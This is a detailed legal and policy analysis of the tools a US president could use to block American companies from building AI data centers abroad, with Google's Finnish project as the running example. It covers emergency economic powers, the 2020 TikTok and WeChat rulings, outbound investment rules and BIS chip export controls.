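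Three years into the program, its critics and defenders agreed that companies had borrowed heavily. Alan Greenspan, then a private consultant, wrote a study for Ashland Oil warning that foreign debt would weaken American companies' overseas subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve economist Hersey (1971), in *Comments on the Greenspan Study for Ashland Oil Company*, called the study "propagandistic". His colleague Samuel Pizer added that the subsidiaries were "expanding rapidly and borrowing in foreign capital markets to do it", and that the extra cost was minor. Neither side was neutral, since Greenspan was writing for a company that the controls might affect and the Fed ran the parallel program for banks. But Pizer described rapid growth even though, as a defender of the controls, he might have been expected to stress how much investment they had prevented.

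The best statistical estimate is lower than the official figure for 1968. *Effects of the foreign direct investments program*, a Virginia Tech study, used data that companies had reported to the office and tried to separate the program's effect from other changes. It found a reduction of about $1 billion in each of the first two years and substantially less after that.

When a company cancels a foreign factory, the balance of payments improves at once, but the country later loses the profits the factory would have sent home and the sales of American equipment to it. The country is in effect borrowing against future income, and the study also calculated the implied interest rate. The rate was "quite high" where the program had reduced investment. It was much lower where companies had borrowed abroad and built anyway, and in those cases the study concluded that the program was neither clearly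 better nor clearly worse than the alternatives.

Piquet had expected this problem from the start. American companies sent $24.8 billion abroad in direct investment between 1954 and 1966 and received $41.7 billion in earnings on their foreign investments. Much of that income came from older projects, so the figures don't show the return on the new ones, but they suggest why limits that helped in 1968 could hurt later.

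### No court ruling, and a slow end

No court appears to have ruled on the regulations while they were in force. Ellicott knew of no challenge in 1969, and the San Diego article found no court decisions on them by late 1973, a few months before they ended. Companies that could borrow abroad or get an exemption had little reason to sue the agency that granted the exemptions. Johnson's program therefore shows that a president could impose such limits and get companies to comply, but not that the limits were lawful.

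President Nixon had promised to remove the controls, but doing so took him five years. In January 1972 Commerce Secretary Maurice Stans proposed announcing that they would end on December 31, 1973. In his memo, which is in the same file as Hersey's, he said about 220 companies were still under restraint. Fed chairman Arthur Burns objected that an announcement could unsettle new exchange-rate agreements. He also warned that it would strengthen unions and some businesses that accused companies of exporting American jobs, an argument unrelated to the payments deficit. The San Diego article suggested that the program's main purpose had become watching and regulating multinational companies.

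By 1974 the dollar no longer had a fixed price in gold, and much of the original reason for the controls was gone. Nixon cut a related tax on buying foreign securities to zero for purchases after January 29, 1974. His administration freed companies from the investment limits in the same round of changes, as Time's *A Step Toward Freedom* reported. Johnson's order was not formally revoked until February 25, 1986, according to the *Executive Orders Disposition Tables*.

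### What Congress changed in 1977

In December 1977 Congress limited section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for peacetime emergencies. Congress let presidents continue measures already in force under section 5(b) on July 1, 1977, which is how the embargo on Cuba survived. The investment limits had ended by then, so Trump could not revive them under section 5(b) without a war.

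IEEPA also set stricter conditions. The president may now use the powers only against the particular foreign threat for which he declared the emergency. He must also report to Congress, and the emergency lapses unless he renews it every year. Johnson could use a 17-year-old declaration about Korea to deal with a shortage of dollars, but Trump would have to declare that American data centers abroad, or something closely connected with them, were part of a foreign threat.

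## A ban under today's emergency powers

Under IEEPA, the law that replaced Johnson's peacetime emergency powers, a president can "prohibit" many dealings in foreign property. A ban on building data centers abroad would raise no money, so it would avoid the problem that defeated Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources*. The law's wording is probably broad enough to cover Google's project in Finland. Trump would have more trouble explaining what foreign threat the project creates and how stopping it would help.

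### Naming the threat

Trump could begin with an executive order that declares a national emergency and describes the unusual and extraordinary foreign threat that IEEPA requires. He could put the ban in the same order or tell the Treasury or Commerce Department to write the details.

Trump would probably have to declare a new emergency, because the U.S. Code requires a new declaration for "any new threat". Two existing emergencies come close to covering a ban. Trump declared one in 2019 over communications technology that foreign adversaries supply to the United States, and President Biden declared one in 2023 over China's progress in sensitive technologies, which American investment can speed up. Neither declaration describes an American company building data centers in a friendly country. But a new declaration requires only his signature, so this requirement would not delay Trump for long.

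Describing a threat that qualifies would be harder. Google chose to build in Finland, and an American company's choice is not a threat from outside the United States. The threat would be foreign under Trump's explanation that "China will take all of them", but no possible meaning of "take" fits the Finnish project well.

China could not easily take control of the buildings, because Google would own them and the Finnish government can block foreign takeovers on security grounds. If the worry is that Chinese companies would rent the computing power, a rule against renting to them would address that and still let Google build. If Trump meant that China would win data-hosting business, a ban could make that more likely, since Chinese companies would not have to compete with Google's new sites.

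Trump also wants to keep the jobs at home. IEEPA covers threats to the economy, and he based some of his 2025 tariffs on an emergency over trade deficits. He would still have to say what foreign governments or companies are doing to draw data centers away, and Finland may be attracting them with little more than cheap power and a cold climate.

IEEPA also requires a president to use its powers only "to deal with" the threat he has declared. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade held that Trump's tariffs over illegal drugs failed this test, because they put pressure on Canada, Mexico and China without dealing with drug trafficking itself. The higher courts decided the case on another ground, so no appeals court has endorsed that reading. If one did, the government would struggle to defend a ban on data centers in Finland as a response to Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast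 Asia. A ban that covered only countries where Chinese companies rent a lot of capacity would be much easier to defend, but it would leave out Finland, the one example Trump gave.

### Foreign property in the Finnish project

The president can prohibit only dealings that involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". A Finnish landowner's interest meets this requirement, because the foreigner does not have to be Chinese or hostile.

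| Part of the project | Who has a foreign interest | What an order could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Buying land | The Finnish seller, who owns it until the sale | The purchase |
| Construction | Finnish contractors, who have rights under their contracts | Signing the contracts or paying for the work |
| Electricity | The Finnish power supplier | The supply contract |
| Funding and equipment | Google's local subsidiary, which is legally a Finnish company | Sending it money or servers |

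Google could hardly build a data center without at least one of these dealings. Even if it already owned the land through an American company and brought in American workers, it would still need Finnish electricity.

The ban would also have to apply to a person or property under US jurisdiction. That clearly includes Google's American parent. The Finnish subsidiary is a harder case, because most IEEPA sanctions bind American companies and their foreign branches but not separate companies organized abroad. Since 2012, however, the sanctions on Iran have also covered foreign companies that Americans own or control, and the American parent is liable for the subsidiary's violations. Trump could copy that model or forbid Google to fund, approve or equip the subsidiary's project.

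Johnson's 1968 limits let companies build with money borrowed abroad, but a ban under IEEPA could apply regardless of who supplied the money. It could also stop Google from leasing space in a Finnish developer's building, because a lease is also a transaction in foreign property. But the ban could not easily stop the developer from putting up the same building and renting it to a European company.

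For most of the years from 1994 to 2018, presidents used IEEPA to keep the country's general export controls in force after the statute behind them had lapsed. Those controls covered shipments to allies as well as enemies. This history partly undercuts an objection Google might raise, that presidents use IEEPA against adversaries and nobody in Finland has done anything wrong. But Congress had originally approved the export controls program, while a ban on overseas data centers would be new.

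### The exemption for information

From the start, Congress exempted personal communications that do not transfer anything of value from the president's power under IEEPA. In 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books arriving from embargoed countries, Congress also exempted the import and export of "informational materials", and in 1994 it extended this to any format or means of transmission. The president may not regulate any of these "directly or indirectly". Data centers store and send films, photographs, news and private messages, so companies would almost certainly raise these exemptions.

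Courts considered it in 2020, when Trump tried to ban two Chinese-owned apps: TikTok, a video app with more than 100 million American users, and WeChat, a messaging and payment app with 19 million regular users in the United States. He relied on the emergency he had declared in 2019 and told the Commerce Department to list the dealings it would prohibit. The TikTok list covered app stores, internet hosting and the networks that keep copies of content close to users, and data centers do much of this work.

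The first case was *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On September 19, 2020, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat ban, mainly because it threatened free speech. Many Chinese Americans had no practical substitute for the app. She also found that the users had not yet shown they were likely to win under IEEPA. They had relied on the exemption for personal communications, not the one for informational materials.

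Eight days later, Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the removal of TikTok from app stores, hours before it would have taken effect. The government argued that it was only regulating contracts between businesses. Nichols replied in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) that the restrictions would at least indirectly regulate the videos and other material users exchanged.

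Two courts then blocked the rest of the TikTok ban, but they disagreed about what "indirectly" means. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), brought by three TikTok creators, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania looked at the ban's effect. The ban would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos, which was enough to make it an indirect restriction, whatever the government intended. In December, in a second opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nichols instead asked what the government was trying to control. In his example, the government might lawfully shut down the New York Times for smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers, but it could not do so to stop propaganda, even by forbidding hosting companies to serve the paper. Trump's TikTok order named Chinese propaganda and the transfer of Americans' data to China as its targets,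 so it failed this test too.

ASIL Insights (2021), published by the American Society of International Law, also contrasts the two courts' reasons. No appeals court settled the disagreement, because President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021.

Under Nichols's approach, whether a data center ban survived in court would depend partly on how the White House explained it. An order about chips, electricity and construction would not be aimed at information, so it would be safer than an order about keeping Americans' data away from China. Nichols looked for the purpose in Trump's order and the department's internal memorandum, so the government could not fix a careless explanation later in its court papers.

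A ban on new buildings would probably also survive the Pennsylvania court's test. Finns could still use Google's search engine and watch YouTube from existing data centers, perhaps with slightly more delay. The exemption protects imports and exports of information, but a file that moves from a user in Helsinki to a server in Finland may be neither. The Pennsylvania court accepted an earlier appeals ruling that the government may restrict information made to order for one customer. That would help the government when a company rents servers to train its own AI model.

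The exemption would matter much more if Trump tried to close data centers already in use. It might also matter in countries that require companies to store data locally, because a construction ban could stop a service from operating there.

### What courts would review

Judges might accept a weak emergency declaration and still block the ban. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania suggested that declaring an emergency may be a political question that courts cannot review, but it held that they can review what the government does under the declaration. The government also argued in *Learning Resources* that courts could not review the declaration, but the Supreme Court ruled on the tariffs without deciding that point. Google would therefore have a better chance arguing that a ban in Finland does not deal with the threat than arguing that the threat does not exist.

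Courts usually defer to presidents' predictions about national security, such as a claim about what China "will take," but the 2020 cases show that this deference has limits. Beeler found considerable evidence about China in general but only "modest" evidence about WeChat, and she noted that the government could have barred the app from official devices instead of banning it for everyone. By the same reasoning, evidence that Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia would be weak support for banning Google's data centers in Finland.

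The government would face a stricter test in court if an agency wrote the ban. Agencies must explain their decisions and consider obvious alternatives, and the Commerce Department lost the TikTok case partly because it had not done so. Trump had separately ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, but the department's ban would have taken effect even if the sale had gone through. An agency that stopped Google from building overseas data centers without considering a simple check on the company's customers instead would also risk losing in court.

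These rules do not bind the president, so Trump could avoid them by writing the whole ban into his order. He would then have to settle many details himself, such as whether an extension to an existing site counts as a new one. Courts could still decide whether the order exceeded IEEPA, as they did with the tariffs.

Companies would also argue, under the major questions doctrine, that Congress had not clearly authorized such a ban. They could say that no president appears to have used IEEPA to stop American companies in general from investing in friendly countries. The affected companies plan to spend huge sums, and one order could redirect an industry.

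This objection would probably be weaker against a ban than it was against tariffs. In *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice Roberts, writing for only three justices on this point, left room for a different answer on "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". The three dissenters would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, and the other three justices did not rely on it. The ordinary meaning of IEEPA's words would also help the government, because the statute expressly lets a president "prohibit" the "acquisition" of foreign property.

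### Fines and licenses

A company that broke the ban could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. Deliberate violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Suppose Google signed a €400 million contract with a Finnish builder after the ban took effect. The maximum civil penalty would be twice that, or €800 million. If Google completed the whole €13 billion project and the government penalized every euro of it once, the maximum would be €26 billion. A 10% tax on the same project would cost €1.3 billion. The government usually settles for much less than the maximum, but a settlement of more than 5% of the €26 billion would exceed the tax.

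Google could pay a tax and keep building, but the ban would still apply after it paid the €800 million fine for the construction contract. Buying electricity or installing servers would be further violations, and executives who knowingly continued could go to prison. American banks and equipment suppliers that helped could also be liable, so Google might be unable to finish the building even if it was willing to keep paying fines.

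Google would need a license to build lawfully, and the government can attach conditions to licenses. It might let Google build in Finland if the company refused Chinese customers, reported large rentals of computing power and allowed inspections. All these conditions would address the risk that China gains access to the servers.

Trump might prefer to make Google build the same amount of capacity in the United States. That condition would be harder to defend, because it would serve his economic aims and do little about access to servers in Finland. A condition requiring a large payment to the Treasury would face the objections to selling licenses that follow from *Learning Resources*. But most companies would be reluctant to sue over a condition, because they would be asking the same government for their next license.

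### Projects already under way

A company that had started building would want compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. TikTok made such a claim in 2020. Nichols did not decide it, but he wrote that TikTok's remaining claims raised at least serious questions.

Older cases are discouraging for companies. In 1988 the Federal Circuit rejected a claim by Americans who had lost their jobs with a Libyan oil company after President Reagan used IEEPA to ban such work. Courts generally treat the loss of a business opportunity differently from the seizure of property. If Google had spent €1 billion on a site in Finland and could sell it unfinished for €700 million, it would recover most of what it had spent. Its claim would be stronger if the ban also stopped it from selling.

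The difficulty of recovering money later would strengthen Google's request for a court to block the ban immediately. Judges normally block a government measure before deciding the case only if it threatens harm that they cannot repair afterward. In *Marland*, the court held that the creators' lost income met this test because the law they were suing under did not allow damages.

Google could also face claims from its Finnish contractors. IEEPA protects companies in American courts when they break a contract in good faith to obey an order, but a Finnish court would not have to follow that rule. Trump could reduce these problems by exempting contracts signed before the ban, although that would let much of the project he complained about go ahead.

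### How Congress could end the ban

When Congress wrote IEEPA, it expected to be able to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers and does not go to the president. The U.S. Code still refers to that procedure. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use such resolutions to override the executive branch. Congress then changed the emergency law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

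The new Democratic majorities could pass a resolution to end the emergency, but if Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. That would require many Republican votes. Congress had not tried to end any IEEPA emergency until 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service report (Casey 2024). In 2025 the Senate voted to end some of the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs, but those resolutions did not become law that year.

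Waiting for the emergency to lapse would probably not help either, because presidents usually renew national emergencies every year. The first one declared under IEEPA, over the American hostages in Iran, has continued since 1979.

### The existing rule on investment abroad

The government already limits what Americans may invest in abroad through an outbound investment rule. Blank Rome's *The COINS Act* traces the rule to Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2023, after several attempts to pass a law failed. In the same order, he declared the 2023 emergency over Chinese technology. The Treasury Department then wrote detailed regulations, which took effect on January 2, 2025 (Sidley, *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025*, 2026).

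The rule forbids some deals and requires Americans to notify the Treasury of others. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) describes it as covering deals with Chinese or Chinese-owned parties, where China includes Hong Kong and Macau. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* lists the covered technologies as semiconductors and microelectronics, AI systems and quantum information technologies. For AI, the rule depends partly on how much computing a company uses to train a model. An American fund may not buy a stake in a private Chinese company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Above 10^23 operations, the fund must at least notify the Treasury.

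Congress put the program into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense bill. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the program now has express authorization from Congress, although the act did not immediately change the existing rule. The program will eventually cover more technologies and five more countries, which Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) lists as Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The act covers Venezuela only while Nicolás Maduro's regime governs it, which may no longer be the case because US forces captured Maduro in January 2026.

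The Treasury has 450 days from the signing to issue new regulations, so its deadline is in March 2027. Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded* explains that the current rule continues to apply until those regulations take effect.

Google's Finnish project falls outside both the current rule and the expanded program. To reach it, the government would have to make several changes:

- Add Finland to the countries covered, or stop using a list of countries. Congress wrote its list into the statute, so the Treasury could not simply add Finland to the new program.
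- Cover foreign companies that Americans own. The current rule is about investment in businesses with ties to China, and Google's Finnish subsidiary has none on that account.
- Treat building or running a data center as a covered activity wherever it happens, regardless of who uses the servers.
- Narrow the exception that lets American companies fund many of their own subsidiaries' operations.

Trump could try to make these changes through a new order under IEEPA instead of the COINS Act. Google would then point out that Congress debated investment abroad for several years and chose to restrict it only for a few adversaries. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the act also lets the president use IEEPA sanctions against certain foreign companies linked to China's defense or surveillance industries, also a narrow target. The government would reasonably answer that Congress added these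 powers without removing the general ones in IEEPA, but Trump would still be relying on his own declaration that a data center in Finland is part of a foreign threat.

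## Export licenses and control of the chip supply

An AI data center needs thousands of advanced chips, and the Commerce Department can require a license to export them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department this power, so Trump would not have to declare an emergency or describe Google's Finnish project as part of a foreign threat. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration used the act to write the AI diffusion rule, which would have required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States if they wanted easy access to most foreign markets.

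The Trump administration never enforced that rule. It formally repealed it on November 19, 2026, the day before Trump threatened companies that build abroad. The Commerce Department could bring back a stricter version within weeks, and companies would have little chance of stopping it in court. But the new rule would restrict overseas data centers only indirectly, through their chips, and the department would have to abandon Trump's own policy of spreading American AI around the world.

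### Powers over goods, not builders

The act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and decides on licenses. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule on a different subject, cites the agency's main powers. BIS may regulate all three kinds of movement for items under US jurisdiction, and may restrict shipments for end uses that it finds threaten national security and foreign policy.

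Congress gave the president much less control over what Americans do abroad than over exports. The act covers their activities only when they involve a short list of subjects, such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. Data centers are not on the list. BIS therefore could not order Google to stop building a data center in Finland, but it could block exports of the chips for it.

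In the 2018 act, Congress also stated that the government should use export controls only as far as necessary to keep other countries from gaining military strength that harms US security, or to significantly further US foreign policy. A 1979 export law had a third purpose, protecting the domestic economy from shortages, which Congress did not repeat in 2018. A rule that kept chips at home to create jobs would therefore fit the act's purposes poorly.

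A rule based on the risk of theft would fit better. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the diffusion rule, BIS found that sending advanced AI models or the means to produce them outside the United States increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when they go to an ally with strong controls of its own. That finding could cover Finland. But BIS also found that American developers may need to build large chip clusters abroad to keep the country's lead in AI, and Google would certainly cite that finding to oppose the rule.

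### Which chips need a license

BIS classifies data center chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs almost 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main controlled category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they pack enough processing into a small area.

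Google designs many of its own AI chips, and recent ones are well above the threshold. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Finland never enters the United States, but BIS can still control it through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US export law to a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or equipment based on them. Nearly every factory for advanced chips depends on such equipment.

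The diffusion rule extended BIS's jurisdiction to advanced chips going anywhere in the world. BIS kept that extension when it repealed most of the rest of the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Shipping these chips to Finland does not ordinarily require a license today, but BIS already claims jurisdiction over them, so it would only have to add the license requirement.

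### How BIS grants and refuses licenses

A company applies to BIS for an export license, and BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. For each kind of request, BIS usually announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial, or decide case by case. It can also create license exceptions, which let companies that meet certain terms ship without applying.

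Trump could have BIS require licenses for Finland and presume denial, which would work much like a ban on AI data centers there. He could also have BIS approve the shipments on conditions. BIS could set the same ones as under an emergency ban, or limit the size of the Finnish sites. (A payment in return for the license would raise separate problems, closer to those of a tariff.)

BIS could do this quickly, because the act lets it issue rules without first publishing a proposal and taking comments. It released its latest chip rule on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later, before the 60-day comment period. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written that rule, so the White House can evidently have a chip rule written when it wants one.

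### Little chance in court

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to explain their decisions, and Commerce lost the TikTok case partly because of that requirement. Congress exempted export controls from court review under that law, so BIS could contradict its own 2025 finding about building abroad without having to justify the change in court.

A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or went entirely beyond its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made the second argument after Commerce restricted its purchases of American goods over forced labor, saying that the 2018 act did not cover human rights. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the restriction because the company had not shown that Commerce had likely violated a clear and specific prohibition. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that this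 sort of claim rarely succeeds.

If Trump kept saying that he wanted the jobs at home, Google's best argument would be that BIS was using a security law for a purpose Congress had left out of it. A court might answer that the act's statement of purposes guides the president but does not bind him, or that foreign policy is broad enough to cover the rule. Google would have a better case than Esquel did, but it would probably still lose.

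### The AI diffusion rule

Under the diffusion rule, BIS required a license for advanced chips going to any country, but eased the requirement depending on the chips' destination and who owned them. BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply.

| Group | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favored | The United States and 18 partners, including Finland, Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Companies based in the group could generally receive chips without a license if they certified how they would use them |
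| Middle | Most other countries, including Poland, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Small orders were exempt; larger ones needed a license within a national limit, or a buyer that BIS had approved |
| Restricted | China, Macau, Russia, Iran and others under US arms embargoes | The existing strict controls stayed in place |

The standard limit for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Each buyer could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without counting toward that limit. Data center operators that passed a security review could install up to about 320,000 H100s per company in each country by 2027. BIS meant these limits to keep clusters in the middle group about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

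An American cloud company could avoid asking for approval country by country by becoming a "universal validated end user". This status let it build in both the favored and middle groups under a single authorization. In return, it had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data center and accept three limits on where it put its computing power. Suppose a company with this status owned the equivalent of one million H100s:

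| Location | Limit | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All other countries together | At most 50% | 500,000 |
| All countries outside the favored group | At most 25% | 250,000 |
| Any one country outside the favored group | At most 7% | 70,000 |

Only the 50% limit applied to Finland, so the company could have put all 500,000 of its foreign chips there. After that, it would have had to install another chip in the United States for each one it added in Finland. BIS counted computing power, so a chip twice as powerful as an H100 counted as two H100s.

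A company could also avoid the 50% limit by not applying for universal status. It could still send chips to Finland under the license exception for favored countries. The owner of the chips would have to promise, among other things, not to resell them outside those countries and not to rent companies from elsewhere enough computing power to train the most advanced models. A company that built only in Finland, Britain and Japan therefore had little reason to accept the limit.

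Even if BIS had applied the limit to every American company, it would probably not have stopped Google's project in Finland. The €13 billion investment is small compared with the $175 billion or more that Alphabet expected to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone, much of it in the United States. To stop the project with such a limit, Trump would have to cap the foreign share far below 50% or set a separate cap for Finland.

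### Why the rule never took effect

Countries in the middle group objected to their placement. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were outside the favored group, although goods normally move freely within the EU. Nvidia and other companies warned that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and hurt diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

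Gayed (2026) claims in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, that the rule drove allied governments toward non-American hardware, but there is little evidence for this. The government never enforced the limits, and nobody outside the United States could have supplied comparable chips in large numbers. The diplomats' objection is more convincing, since a country that learns it ranks below its neighbors may resent the ranking before any limit applies.

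On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Trump could have left in place the part that required large cloud companies to keep half of their computing power in the US, if that had been all he wanted.

The replacement took 18 months. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The unenforced rule stayed on the books, and the law firm Pillsbury said this left companies to judge the risk themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whether the announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to report new rules to Congress. The office issued its decision in May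 2026.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the worldwide license requirement and the limits on cloud companies. It added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk that buyers would divert chips. But it exempted chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports. Gayed says that the reports are monthly and that the first reporting cycle began on December 1.

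Under the new country requirement, Google therefore doesn't need a license to send chips to its data centers in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company generally does. BIS evidently believes that American ownership helps prevent diversion. The next day, Trump threatened the same American owners.

The Commerce Secretary can add to the five countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. That would be a quick way to cover Finland, but the provision is for countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and BIS put Finland in its lowest-risk group in 2025. If BIS extended the exemption for American companies to Finland, Finnish buyers would be restricted but Google could still build there. To stop Google, BIS would have to write an exception for Finland that treated American companies worse than it treats them in Malaysia.

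The rule also requires companies to get a license before supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other restricted countries. BIS counts linked data centers together and exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online stores use. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

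This control applies in Finland too, so Trump would have a harder time justifying a ban there by pointing to Chinese companies that rent chips.

### Trump's policy of exporting AI

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI. He told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages, including chips, cloud services, models and security. The government can provide loans and diplomatic help for the packages it selects. Companies still have to follow export controls, but the order's stated aim is to spread American AI so that other countries depend less on AI from US adversaries. BIS repeated a commitment to "global adoption of American technology" in its November 2026 press release.

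Trump's administration has also backed particular projects abroad:

- In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle are among the American companies involved in its first phase. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home.
- In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed a technology agreement and American companies announced large investments. Microsoft alone promised $30 billion over four years, about half of it for building cloud and AI infrastructure. The agreement is not legally binding, and Washington suspended work on it that December over other trade disputes.
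- In November 2025 Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The United States also signed technology agreements with Japan and South Korea that autumn.

These commitments would not legally stop Trump. He can revoke an executive order, and BIS can suspend or revoke a license. BIS would not need a new rule to block advanced chip exports to the Gulf, because exporters still need licenses to ship there and BIS could start refusing them.

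Withholding chips would cause practical problems. The Emirates might stop investing in American data centers if the United States withheld chips from theirs. Governments that chose American suppliers would learn that the same president can approve a project and cancel it a year later. Many of them already had this objection to the diffusion rule. Companies would be left with leases and electricity contracts for sites they could not fill with chips.

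Trump could let foreign companies buy American chips while forbidding American companies to run data centers abroad. That would preserve Nvidia's sales, but the United States would give up some control over who uses the chips. If Google owns servers in Finland, the government can question its executives and inspect its records in California. It would have less power over a Finnish or Emirati owner.

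### Putting American buyers first

Congress has considered a milder approach. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have required chip companies to certify that they had offered their chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or another country under an arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Nvidia opposed it, saying its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of chips, and Congress left it out of the final law that December.

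A later House bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block some chip sales to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. Any such bill will expire if it has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

BIS has already adopted part of the idea without Congress. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Sellers must show that US supply is sufficient and that the exports will not take factory capacity away from American orders. They may send China at most half as many of each chip as they sell to American customers.

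These measures would do little to limit Google's data centers in Finland, even if BIS extended them to friendly countries. Because Google is an American buyer wherever it installs its chips, a right of first refusal for American companies would help it get chips for Finland ahead of European competitors. To serve Trump's purpose, the government would have to give priority to data centers in the United States, whoever owned them.

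The Defense Production Act of 1950 might allow the president to control the chip supply. The president can use it to make companies fill national defense orders before other orders, and to allocate scarce materials. In April 2020 the Trump administration used the act to keep masks and medical gloves in the country by requiring exporters to get approval from the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

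Priority orders under the Defense Production Act can delay foreign data centers, but only while chips are scarce. Suppose Nvidia planned to deliver 20,000 chips to a data center in Finland in March, and the government gave priority to an order for 15,000 chips for a military data center in Virginia. If Nvidia had no other chips available, the Finnish site would get 5,000 in March and wait for the rest. To control the general civilian supply, the president must find that the chips are scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. The act gives him no direct power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

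Congress has to keep renewing the powers to set priorities and allocate goods, which were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A new order in December would be valid only if Congress had extended them.

### What chip controls would miss

Most of the ordinary processors, memory and storage in a data center fall outside the controls on AI chips. If BIS refused licenses for Finland, Google could still legally put up the buildings and use them for email, photographs and video, though it might lose much of the reason for a €13 billion investment.

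Chips already overseas are harder to control because a license covers an export, a reexport or a transfer, and a company that keeps using chips it owns is normally doing none of these. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) said genuine data center operators who otherwise follow the rules do not have to stop using chips they already have. A new license requirement would also give companies a reason to ship as many chips as possible before it took effect. But AI chips become outdated within several years, and BIS could refuse to license the replacements.

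Google could also rent computing power from a Finnish company. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The November rule narrows that position by requiring a license for chips that serve Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the control also applies if a data center starts serving those customers after the chips arrive.

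BIS could use the same method to require a license for chips in any foreign data center that serves American companies. It would have to find that an American company's use of computing power in a country such as Finland threatens national security or foreign policy, although for decades it has treated American companies as the safer customers.

Foreign operators could avoid American chips by buying from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier. So far they have had little reason to, because Huawei's chips are less advanced, its production is limited, and most of its output goes to customers in China. Google would be very unlikely to buy them for a data center in Finland. But if the United States cut off supplies to friendly countries, Huawei would find customers there more easily as its production grew.

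## Tariffs and export fees on AI chips

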